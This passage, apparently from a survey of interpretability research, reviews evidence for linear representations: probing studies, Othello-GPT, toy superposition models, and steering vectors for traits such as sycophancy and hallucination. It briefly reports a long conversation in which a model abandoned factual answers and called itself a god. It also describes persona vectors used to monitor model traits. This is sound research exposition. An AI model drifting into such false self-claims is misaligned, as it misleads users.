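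The truth probes also worked on new topics. After training only on comparisons of numbers, they classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, so they cannot have merely memorised facts about numbers.

But the directions did not always agree. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction, and statements with "smaller than" separated in the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models can represent intermediate properties, such as a close association between two terms. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a plain statement linking them tends to be true and a negated one tends to be false. Probes generalised better when trained on statements together with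 their opposites, presumably because such a property then no longer predicts the labels.

The study also compared ways of choosing a direction. Logistic regression is fitted to find the direction that best separates the two classes, and this direction tilts away from other features that would interfere. In the earlier example with "cat" and "happy", it would be something like the probe vector for happy, (0, 1). Subtracting the average non-happy activation from the average happy activation would instead give a direction close to the representation vector, (1, 1), provided that cat-strength is about the same in both groups.

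The two kinds of direction classified statements about equally well in the larger models, but they had different effects when Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations. On their scale, 0 meant that the model's answers did not change, and 1 meant that it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of averages scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and logistic regression scored 0.33. The difference of averages did better in 14 of 16 comparisons. High classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the direction the model uses.

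The study used only linear probing methods, so it does not show whether the activations hold further information about truth in a non-linear form. It also used simple statements, which cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

### Five classifiers on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They were mainly studying another method, but they needed strong conventional probes to compare it with, so they trained five kinds of classifier on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The questions included whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a message is spam. They trained the classifiers on activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, taken at the last token of each text.

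The two linear classifiers both used logistic regression, one on the full activation and the other on only the directions in which the activations vary most. Of the three non-linear classifiers, one labelled an example according to the most similar training examples, one combined many small decision trees, and one was a neural network with up to three hidden layers. Tuning was limited to ten attempts per classifier. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, logistic regression on the full activation most often had the highest AUC on new examples.

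This extends the result for places and dates to many unrelated concepts. But there were fewer training examples than entries in an activation, and simple classifiers have an advantage when data are scarce. A non-linear classifier might need many more examples to exploit a non-linear code. The result also held only "most often", so a non-linear classifier may have won on some datasets, and a count of wins does not show by how much.

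The scores varied widely. On a sample of the datasets, logistic regression reached an AUC of 1.000 for detecting the phrase "living room", 0.750 for politicians and 0.695 for true-or-false questions about common sense. The low scores might come from non-linear features, or from the model not having worked out the answer by the last token.

Some probes succeeded by detecting a different property from the one in the label. One dataset was labeled by whether a person or an AI had written each text, but the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression probe on ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Its success is still evidence of linear information about punctuation, but not about authorship.

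A linear feature can also look non-linear if researchers probe for the wrong property. This happened with a small network trained on the board game Othello, whose representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers labelled the pieces as the player's own and the opponent's instead of black and white. When a non-linear probe outperforms a linear one, it may therefore only mean that the researcher has not yet found the property that the network represents.

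### Relations that a linear map captures

Probes for places or truth ask about one property at a time. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked about whole relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the", many non-linear layers turn the activation $s$ for "Miles Davis" into a final activation $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet". They tested whether a single linear step could replace all those layers:

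$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all musicians. Each entry of $W$ is how much one entry of $o$ changes when one entry of $s$ changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. This average underestimates the size of the changes, so the number $\beta$ corrects for it. The formula was then tested on new subjects by counting how often it gave the same answer as the full model.

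They tested 47 relations, using only examples that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear step reproduced the model's answer for a majority of subjects. They could also work in reverse, calculating how to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar". These edits tended to succeed for the relations where the linear step gave the right answers.

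The linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between companies and their chief executives. GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of its answers at any layer. They attribute this to the model retrieving the name in a more complicated, non-linear way. They note that the methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer.

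This is some of the best probing evidence for non-linearity in a language model, but it concerns how the model computes its output from the company's activation. A name could still be linearly accessible in that activation even if the computation is not linear. The maps also came from only eight examples, and the study did not train a non-linear map for comparison.

A later paper, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), trained linear probes on more examples per relation to predict the vector that the model uses to output the answer. The probes were scored on how high the correct answer ranked among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The score is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. At the best layer, probes averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The company score covers several relations, so it does not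 resolve the question for chief executives, but it shows that linear information can exist where an earlier linear method missed it.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) defines a linear relation more strictly than Hernandez and colleagues did. It requires a linear classifier to reconstruct the model's probabilities for all the relevant answers from the subject's activation. Hernandez and colleagues checked only the most likely token, so a relation could pass their test and fail this one.

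### Common facts are more often linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) reported the link between linear maps and training data mentioned earlier in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They counted how often the two members of each pair, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared together in the training data. They then fitted the same kind of linear map and measured how often they could use it to change the model's answer to a chosen one. In the two OLMo models, whose training data are public, this success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the pairs appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subjects appeared on their own.

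The average success rate exceeded 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together more than about 1,000 times for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for an OLMo model with 1 billion. This held regardless of how far training had progressed, so even an early version of a model usually had a good linear map for a relation whose pairs had already appeared together often enough.

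In most cases, accuracy and linearity rose together, but the linear map sometimes failed on rarer facts that the model had learned. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, while edits with the linear map worked for only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The relation between products and the companies that make them showed a similar gap. Merullo and colleagues say it is still an open question how the models recall these facts.

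Researchers usually probe for well-known concepts because they need many reliably labeled examples, most of which the model gets right. If common concepts are more likely to be represented linearly, these probes will overestimate the share of the model's features that are linear. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear whether linear representations are more prevalent for common concepts or just easier to find with current methods.

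In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) also kept only examples that the models could already answer. They studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each level, they fitted a linear map from a member to its group and used it to give each group a direction. They trained and tested on separate branches of the hierarchy; for locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose the correct group for 52% of research topics, 68% of locations and 93% of organisations. It beat two simpler linear methods, but the comparison included no non-linear ones, so it cannot show how much information the linear maps missed.

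### A probe can do the work itself

A probe may also compute a property that the network does not represent. Suppose a probe is trained to label words as nouns or verbs. The activation for "table" usually contains enough information to identify the word, so a flexible probe could memorise a list of nouns. Testing it on new sentences would not reveal this, because they contain mostly the same words.

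In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* to check whether a probe is memorising labels, and Hernandez and colleagues mention it as a remedy. The researcher gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned labels invented after it was trained, so any success comes from the probe's own memorising. A probe is informative only if it does much better on the real task than on the control task.

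Control tasks matter even more for non-linear probes, which can memorise and compute more than linear ones. In the square example, a neural network probe that reads the French and question features can compute their exclusive-or itself, so its success would not show that the language model represents the exclusive-or. A non-linear probe can therefore exaggerate how much non-linear structure a model has, while a linear probe can miss it.

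A network may represent a property without that property influencing its output. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights resembled their probes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found one that tracked release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of when a song, film or book came out. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues test for the same kind of influence in relations. For most of the 113 datasets, the only evidence is the probe's score.

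### Exclusive-ors that linear probes can read

In the LessWrong discussion of exclusive-ors, Marks reported in 2024 that linear probes could also read the exclusive-or of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features from a language model's activations. It is hard to see why a model would need a feature for most of these combinations.

Exclusive-or features may arise as by-products, because a weighted sum can recover the exclusive-or of two features once the activation also contains their product. Let $a$ be 1 for French texts and $b$ be 1 for questions, and let each be 0 otherwise. A neuron that responds only to French questions outputs $ab$, and the weighted sum $a + b - 2ab$ then gives the exclusive-or, even if no part of the model uses it.

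The neuron does not need to be this specific. If its output for the four kinds of text is $h(a,b)$, the exclusive-or becomes linearly accessible whenever

$$h(1,1) - h(1,0) - h(0,1) + h(0,0) \neq 0$$

A probe can read the combination of two features with the help of any neuron whose response to both together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone, all measured relative to its output when neither is present. Large models have huge numbers of neurons, so many combinations could become readable this way, as long as the difference is large enough to stand out from the interference of other features.

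If this explanation is right, linear probes should succeed fairly easily on large models, so each success is weaker evidence for a dedicated linear feature. Properties that are non-linear in sense (c) would also be hard to find in such models, whether or not the models store the information they use along fixed directions.

A probe can also fail on new data because exclusive-ors are readable from the activations. If the training texts include no questions, "French" and the exclusive-or of French and question have identical labels, and the probe may learn a mixture of the two. On questions, the two labels are opposite, so the exclusive-or part pushes the probe towards the wrong answer. The truth probes had the same problem with negation.

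### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

Such a reversal can happen within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They trained the probes to tell factual from non-factual answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They took the activations from the token "Yes" or "No" after the question, so they could examine both answers, whichever one the model would have given.

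Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the probe's readings reversed, so it classified false answers as factual. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. One explanation is that the probes had found a direction for "the answer to give here", which normally coincides with the factual answer. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in both situations.

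This improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it began by describing the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The probe came to rate factual answers to questions about the conversation's topic as non-factual, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed this pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions.

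The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In an argument between two AI models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories caused much smaller changes, even when they covered similar topics. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The study covers only a few conversations, and its probes read the activations after the answer, so it does not show that these directions cause the model's answers.

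The implications for the linear representation hypothesis depend on what the direction represents. If it represents "what the current character would assert", its meaning may have stayed the same throughout, and the researchers mislabelled an ordinary linear feature as factuality. But if the model represents factuality along different directions as the conversation changes, no fixed direction captures it, and a probe would need to take the context into account. Training linear and non-linear probes on the same large set of varied conversations could help separate these cases. If a linear probe stayed accurate on new conversations, factuality would have a stable direction. If only the non-linear probe stayed accurate, researchers would need control tasks to show that it was not working out the answer itself.

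## Small trained networks whose structure can be checked

When a linear probe fails on a language model, it is hard to tell whether the model stores the property non-linearly, stores a slightly different property, or doesn't store it at all. This is easier to tell with small networks trained on artificial tasks, because researchers write the rules of the task and can work out what a network must keep track of, then check how it does so.

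### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues used a toy network to demonstrate superposition. It receives a list $x$ of five made-up features. Each one is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into two numbers, $h$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

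The matrix $W$ gives each feature a direction in the plane, and the network uses that same direction to recover the feature. It then adds a constant from $b$, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces the squared error, giving more weight to errors on features the researchers declared important.

If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and doesn't store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

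An opposite pair stores two features as the single number $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ is 0.7 and $x_2$ is 0, the readings are 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU turns the second into the correct 0. If $x_1$ is still 0.7 but $x_2$ is 0.5, the stored number is 0.2 and both readings are wrong. At 80% sparsity, exactly one member of a pair is active 32% of the time, and both are active only 4% of the time. The pentagon is more prone to error because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The network learns a negative $b$, which reduces these false readings, and slightly longer vectors, which compensate for the effect of $b$ on the correct ones.

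In a larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. This seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who suspected that the shapes were partly specific to the toy model.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to store more linear features than there are dimensions, with a non-linear step to reduce interference when the features are read out. It can't show that networks tend to learn linear codes when non-linear ones are possible, because its storage step is a matrix multiplication, which can only store features linearly.

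Whether a network needs that non-linear step depends on the design. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU, used 100 features in two dimensions, and scored the network only on one target feature at a time. When they activated each feature alone, its own reading was the highest for 31 of the 100 features in one network, and for more than 50 when training examples contained fewer other features. Commenters objected that ignoring false readings makes the task unrealistically easy, since a real network has to read its features with little error. Roe and Goldstein acknowledged that their scoring rule acts as a hidden non-linear step.

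The shapes also change when features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* replaced the made-up features with the presence or absence of 10,000 words in passages of Wikipedia text. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, because the pattern of which months appear together in passages is also cyclic. Overlap between correlated features can be useful. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which often appears with it.

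In this experiment, each month has its own direction by design, and several months can be present at once. A circle of months in a plot can therefore come from ordinary linear features that occur together in a cyclic pattern, so the circle alone is not enough to show that a network has a multi-dimensional feature.

### A board that looked non-linear

The toy model forces features to be linear, but a transformer trained on a game can learn either linear or non-linear ones. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations on 20 million random games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing a black or white disc on a board of 64 squares. Each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The transformer was given only lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", and learned to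 predict a legal next move.

The trained network, Othello-GPT, had an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

Whether a move is legal depends on the current board, which is not in the network's input. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares and the best non-linear probe on 1.7%. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe were wrong at least 25% of the time. This means the trained network had done most of the computation needed to identify the board, and the non-linear probe was not working it out from a scrambled record of the moves.

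They also checked that the network used this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits even worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

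Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Their evidence included a large gap between the probes, a comparison with an untrained network, and successful edits, which is more than most probing studies collect.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network with different labels. Nanda had noticed a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. The three researchers therefore labelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. Their best probes scored as follows:

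| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same.

The original labels turned the problem into an exclusive-or. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

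$$\text{colour} = t \times m$$

This is the product $xy$ from the earlier example of the square with French texts and questions. A network can store $t$ and $m$ along fixed directions even though no weighted sum of them gives the colour. The "mine" direction means black on one move and white on the next, so over a whole game it does not indicate colour.

The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong 23.5% of the time. Li and colleagues found an error rate of 20.4%, and Nanda and colleagues found 25% with the old labels, so their linear probes had apparently learned very little about colour. The non-linear probe probably succeeded by multiplying $t$ and $m$ itself.

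The new directions also worked for editing. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "theirs" direction at each layer reduced the average number of errors to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the more complicated method of Li and colleagues. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. This also suggests that the network tracks discs by owner.

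The linear representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules when few empty squares remain.

Their main result has held up. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work that found linear representations of the board in networks of other sizes, including a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

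The linear probes still leave out some of the board's structure. They use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from shared parts instead. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state, and a linear map $M$ that turns the activation $h$ into a matrix:

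$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top}\, M(h)\, f_c$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with fewer than 60% of the linear probes' parameters. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. Combining the probe's parts gave almost exactly the same directions as training the linear probes separately.

For any one square and state, the score is still a weighted sum of the activation, so the linear result still holds. But we could have 192 successful linear probes and not notice that their directions follow a common pattern.

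### What one successful prediction is worth

Before anyone had found a linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT, people disagreed about whether there was one. Chris Olah correctly predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both the original study and the reanalysis, thought the representation was non-linear.

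How strongly this result favors the strong form of the hypothesis depends on how likely the result was under the other view. Suppose someone who believes the strong form was almost certain that a linear representation of the board existed, while someone who expects a mixture of linear and non-linear features gave it a 50% chance. The result doubles the odds of the first view relative to the second. If the second person had given it an 80% chance, because they also expect most features to be linear, the odds rise by only a quarter.

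Othello-GPT was a harder test than an ordinary successful probe, since it attracted attention because linear probes had failed. If non-linear features were common, we would expect to find them in cases like this, so 50% is more reasonable here than 80%. On the other hand, the prediction left open which labels would work, so if Nanda and colleagues had found nothing, a supporter could have replied that they hadn't yet tried the right ones.

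Researchers can always give that reply, because they can describe any code as linear if they are free to choose any labels. The labels "mine" and "theirs" have more support than that. One simple rule, taken from the game and not from the activations, covers all 64 squares and every move. Changing activations along the resulting directions also changes the network's behaviour as expected, and other parts of the network fit the same description. Without such support, a new label may only redescribe a non-linear code.

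### Beliefs that form a fractal

In some tasks, theory predicts both the content and the shape of a representation. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. These are simple random machines that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step.

One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point should give each of the three positions a probability of ⅓. If the first digit they see is a 1, it could be the fixed 1 (probability ⅓) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (probability ⅙). The first explanation is twice as likely, so the observer should now give probability ⅔ to a random digit coming next and ⅓ to the fixed 0. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random one,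 so a 0 will follow.

An ideal observer's three probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new token moves that point. For the machine in the main experiment, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activation to the three probabilities, and its predictions closely reproduced the fractal.

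The regression did not create the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the regression's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A second machine had 36 possible beliefs, many of which led to the same probabilities for the next token. The regression failed on the final layer but worked on the joined activations of all layers. The final layer is used only to produce the next-token probabilities, so the network can merge beliefs there that it kept separate in earlier layers. A probe on any one layer could therefore miss information that the network spreads across several.

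Linear reading succeeds in this study, even though the pattern looks very complicated, because each of the three probabilities is linearly accessible. The formula for updating beliefs includes a division, which is non-linear, but the network stores the result linearly. But the probabilities depend on each other, so the belief as a whole is more like a multi-dimensional feature than a set of independent ones. Three separate probes would each recover one probability without revealing the fractal that the probabilities form together.

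### Addition on a circle

A circle is the natural representation for sums that wrap around, as on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. If the network represents each hour as an angle, it doesn't need to subtract 12. The 9 becomes 270° and the 5 becomes 150°, and they add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

Researchers who took apart small transformers trained on such sums, usually with a prime number in place of 12, found that they can use this method. The network places each number on several circles, with a different spacing between consecutive numbers on each. It combines the coordinates of the two inputs $a$ and $b$ with the rule

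$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and a similar rule for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score of $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Using several circles makes the correct answer stand out more clearly from its neighbours.

The circle is non-linear in sense (a) because the calculation needs both coordinates. The cosine alone can't distinguish 3 o'clock from 9 o'clock. But the circle can still satisfy scaling. In the ideal version of the calculation, doubling the vector for $a$ doubles every score, so the same answer still has the highest score.

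Linear probes for single numbers would succeed, as with the compass bearing, without revealing the circle that the network uses to add them. Language models contain related shapes, including helices for numbers, but the reason training might produce them is clearest in the small networks.

### A code that standard probes miss

The small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which code a symbol's position by the size of its vector, are a more serious exception. Reading their code takes several steps. Suppose the network stores the string "B, A, D" with each vector a quarter as long as the one before:

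$$h = v_B + \tfrac{1}{4}v_A + \tfrac{1}{16}v_D$$

The largest part of $h$ is the vector for B, so the network outputs B. It then receives B as its next input and removes $v_B$ from the state, which leaves A as the largest part, and so on. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

With 30 symbols and nine positions, a network that gave each combination its own direction would need 270 directions, while the onion code needs only 30. Networks with 256 entries mostly used a different linear code, which stored pairs of neighbouring symbols in separate subspaces. Small networks that did not receive their own output as input also learned a linear code, presumably because they could not remove one symbol at a time.

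Relabelling can make the onion code linear in one respect. If we define 270 yes-or-no features, such as "A is in second place" with the fixed vector $\tfrac14 v_A$, then the state is a sum of feature vectors, as in the formula for linear representation. But the code still isn't linear under scaling, because multiplying the vector for "A is in second place" by four gives the vector for "A is in first place".

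When Csordás and colleagues trained probes on networks with 64 entries, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary non-linear one could recover the sequence. Only probes that removed the symbols one by one succeeded, and one designed for the onion code was right about 98% of the time. This weakens the usual comparison between linear and non-linear probes, because if a linear probe and an ordinary non-linear one had both failed on a language model, researchers would probably have concluded that the model did not store the sequence.

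Edits based on the onion code worked about 95% of the time even in networks with 512 entries or more, but edits based on linear subspaces worked there too, so a successful edit can fit more than one description of a code. The onion description is convincing for the smallest networks because the linear edits failed in them.

The onion code suits only information that a network reads in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models might still face similar pressure, because they must represent a huge number of features in a comparatively small residual stream.

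### One feature in eight

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition, shows what a feature that is non-linear in sense (c) looks like in tests. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, trained a small network to detect eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mention food or a person. It told entrants that one layer represented seven of the properties linearly, and asked them to find and explain the eighth.

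One entrant trained a linear and a non-linear probe for each property on that layer, which has 64 entries. For seven properties, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while the non-linear probe scored 0.987.

The same entrant found that most of the information about countries lay along the direction for food. Texts that mention food fall on one side of zero and those that don't fall on the other. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero on either side, while the rest lie further out. In simplified numbers:

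| Food | Country | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | +2 |
| yes | yes | +1 |
| no | yes | −1 |
| no | no | −2 |

A threshold on the squared position separates texts with a country, at +1 and −1, from the others, at +2 and −2, because the squares are 1 and 4. No single threshold on the position itself can do this. In the actual network, the squared position predicted countries with an AUC of 0.976. The four kinds of text were about equally common, so the network was not relying on a correlation between food and countries.

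Another entrant checked that the network used this distance. In this analysis, the feature lay in a plane, with texts with a country near the centre and texts without one around them. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer about countries 82.1% of the time, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. The answers about the other seven properties changed in at most 1.2% of cases.

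We can try to describe this case linearly as well. Let $f$ be +1 for texts that mention food and −1 otherwise, and let $k$ be the same for countries. The positions in the table are exactly $1.5f - 0.5fk$. If the network also stored $f$ along another direction, a weighted sum could subtract it and recover $fk$, which indicates whether the text mentions exactly one of the two. The formula works, but that combination isn't useful for the network's task, whereas a player needs to know "mine" and "theirs".

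We can't use the puzzle to estimate how often non-linear features arise, because BlueDot built the network to contain one. The puzzle does show that standard tools can find such a feature once someone has a label for it. The feature was also non-linear at only one layer. A linear probe for countries was right 99% of the time one layer earlier and 96% one layer later.

The competition also asked entrants to train a network with an even stranger code, which proved hard. One team tried to make a network store whether a text was positive or negative only as a distance from the centre. The distance predicted the answer with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 0.93, even though the team had trained the network to remove the linear information. Stronger training against it damaged the other features. In a network that small, at least, a non-linear code can easily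 exist alongside a linear copy of the same information, and a successful linear probe would not reveal the non-linear code.

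## Changing behaviour by adding a direction

A linear probe can detect information that a language model never uses, so researchers use steering to check whether a direction affects the output. In Othello-GPT, the rules of the game determine how steering should change the output. No such rules exist for a concept like flattery in a large language model, so researchers have to rely on controls and the pattern of the responses.

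### Building and testing a steering vector

A common method, *contrastive activation addition*, starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a question followed by a flattering answer and the same question followed by an honest one. Researchers record the activations $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the two texts in each pair at one layer, then average the differences over all $N$ pairs:

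$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Other differences between the texts tend to cancel if they are random, so $v$ should mostly contain the direction for flattery. While the model runs, the researchers replace the activation $a$ with $a + \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ sets the strength. A negative $\lambda$ should make the answers less flattering.

Adding a large enough vector in any direction will change the output, so a fair test compares $v$ with random vectors of the same length. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) made this comparison for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors worked substantially better than both the random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels.

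Researchers usually try several strengths. Unlike a successful probe, a steady response shows that later layers react to the direction and that a longer vector produces more of the same effect, as we would expect if intensity works by scaling. In the recurrent networks with the onion code, adding more of the vector for "A" would instead move "A" to an earlier place in the string.

But almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes local from global linearity. The linear representation hypothesis predicts that one direction works throughout activation space, so if it is true, a steering vector should also work on inputs unlike those used to produce it.

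The method also misses some features. In the square of French texts and questions, the two "yes" corners of the exclusive-or and the two "no" corners both average to (0, 0), so the steering vector is zero. If a model stores a feature only in this form, researchers cannot use a difference of averages to steer the model with it.

### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates positive from negative text. They filled a template for short film reviews with words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". Five methods found similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities of at least 0.73. A random direction had a cosine similarity of no more than 0.02 with any of them.

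They then took pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment and copied only the part of the activation along the sentiment direction from one review to the other. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, using the difference of averages as the direction reversed the predicted sentiment for 82% of the template reviews but only 17% of phrases from real reviews. A direction trained specifically to reverse the prediction did so for 100% of the template reviews and 54% of the real phrases, and a random direction did so for less than 1% of either.

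Tigges and colleagues also trained subspaces with two and three dimensions. These did no better on the template reviews, and on the real ones their success rates fell to 49% and 39%. The experiment therefore provided no evidence that sentiment is multi-dimensional, although the extra dimensions may have overfitted the templates. When they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction as the model continued a glowing review, the continuation gradually became negative and stayed fairly coherent.

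Researchers later found that one direction captures only part of the difference between a positive and a negative text. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared positive and negative accounts of 221 events, written in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between positive and negative accounts had nearly the same direction for every tone and audience. But for a typical pair, this shared direction made up only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

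Both texts in a pair have the same tone. If sentiment and tone were just two directions added together, tone would cancel out of the difference. It doesn't, so either tone changes how the models represent sentiment, or the pairs also differ in other features. For example, an enthusiastic complaint might express outrage and a restrained one disappointment, and each emotion could have its own direction. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the remainder isn't all noise. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the tone components of the remainder, blind judges preferred the result for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs.

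### Personas and emotions

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the difference of averages to character traits. Their method builds a *persona vector* from only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident, or measure activations along it to monitor the trait. Later researchers built two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions and found that they could combine traits by adding vectors, as composition by addition predicts.

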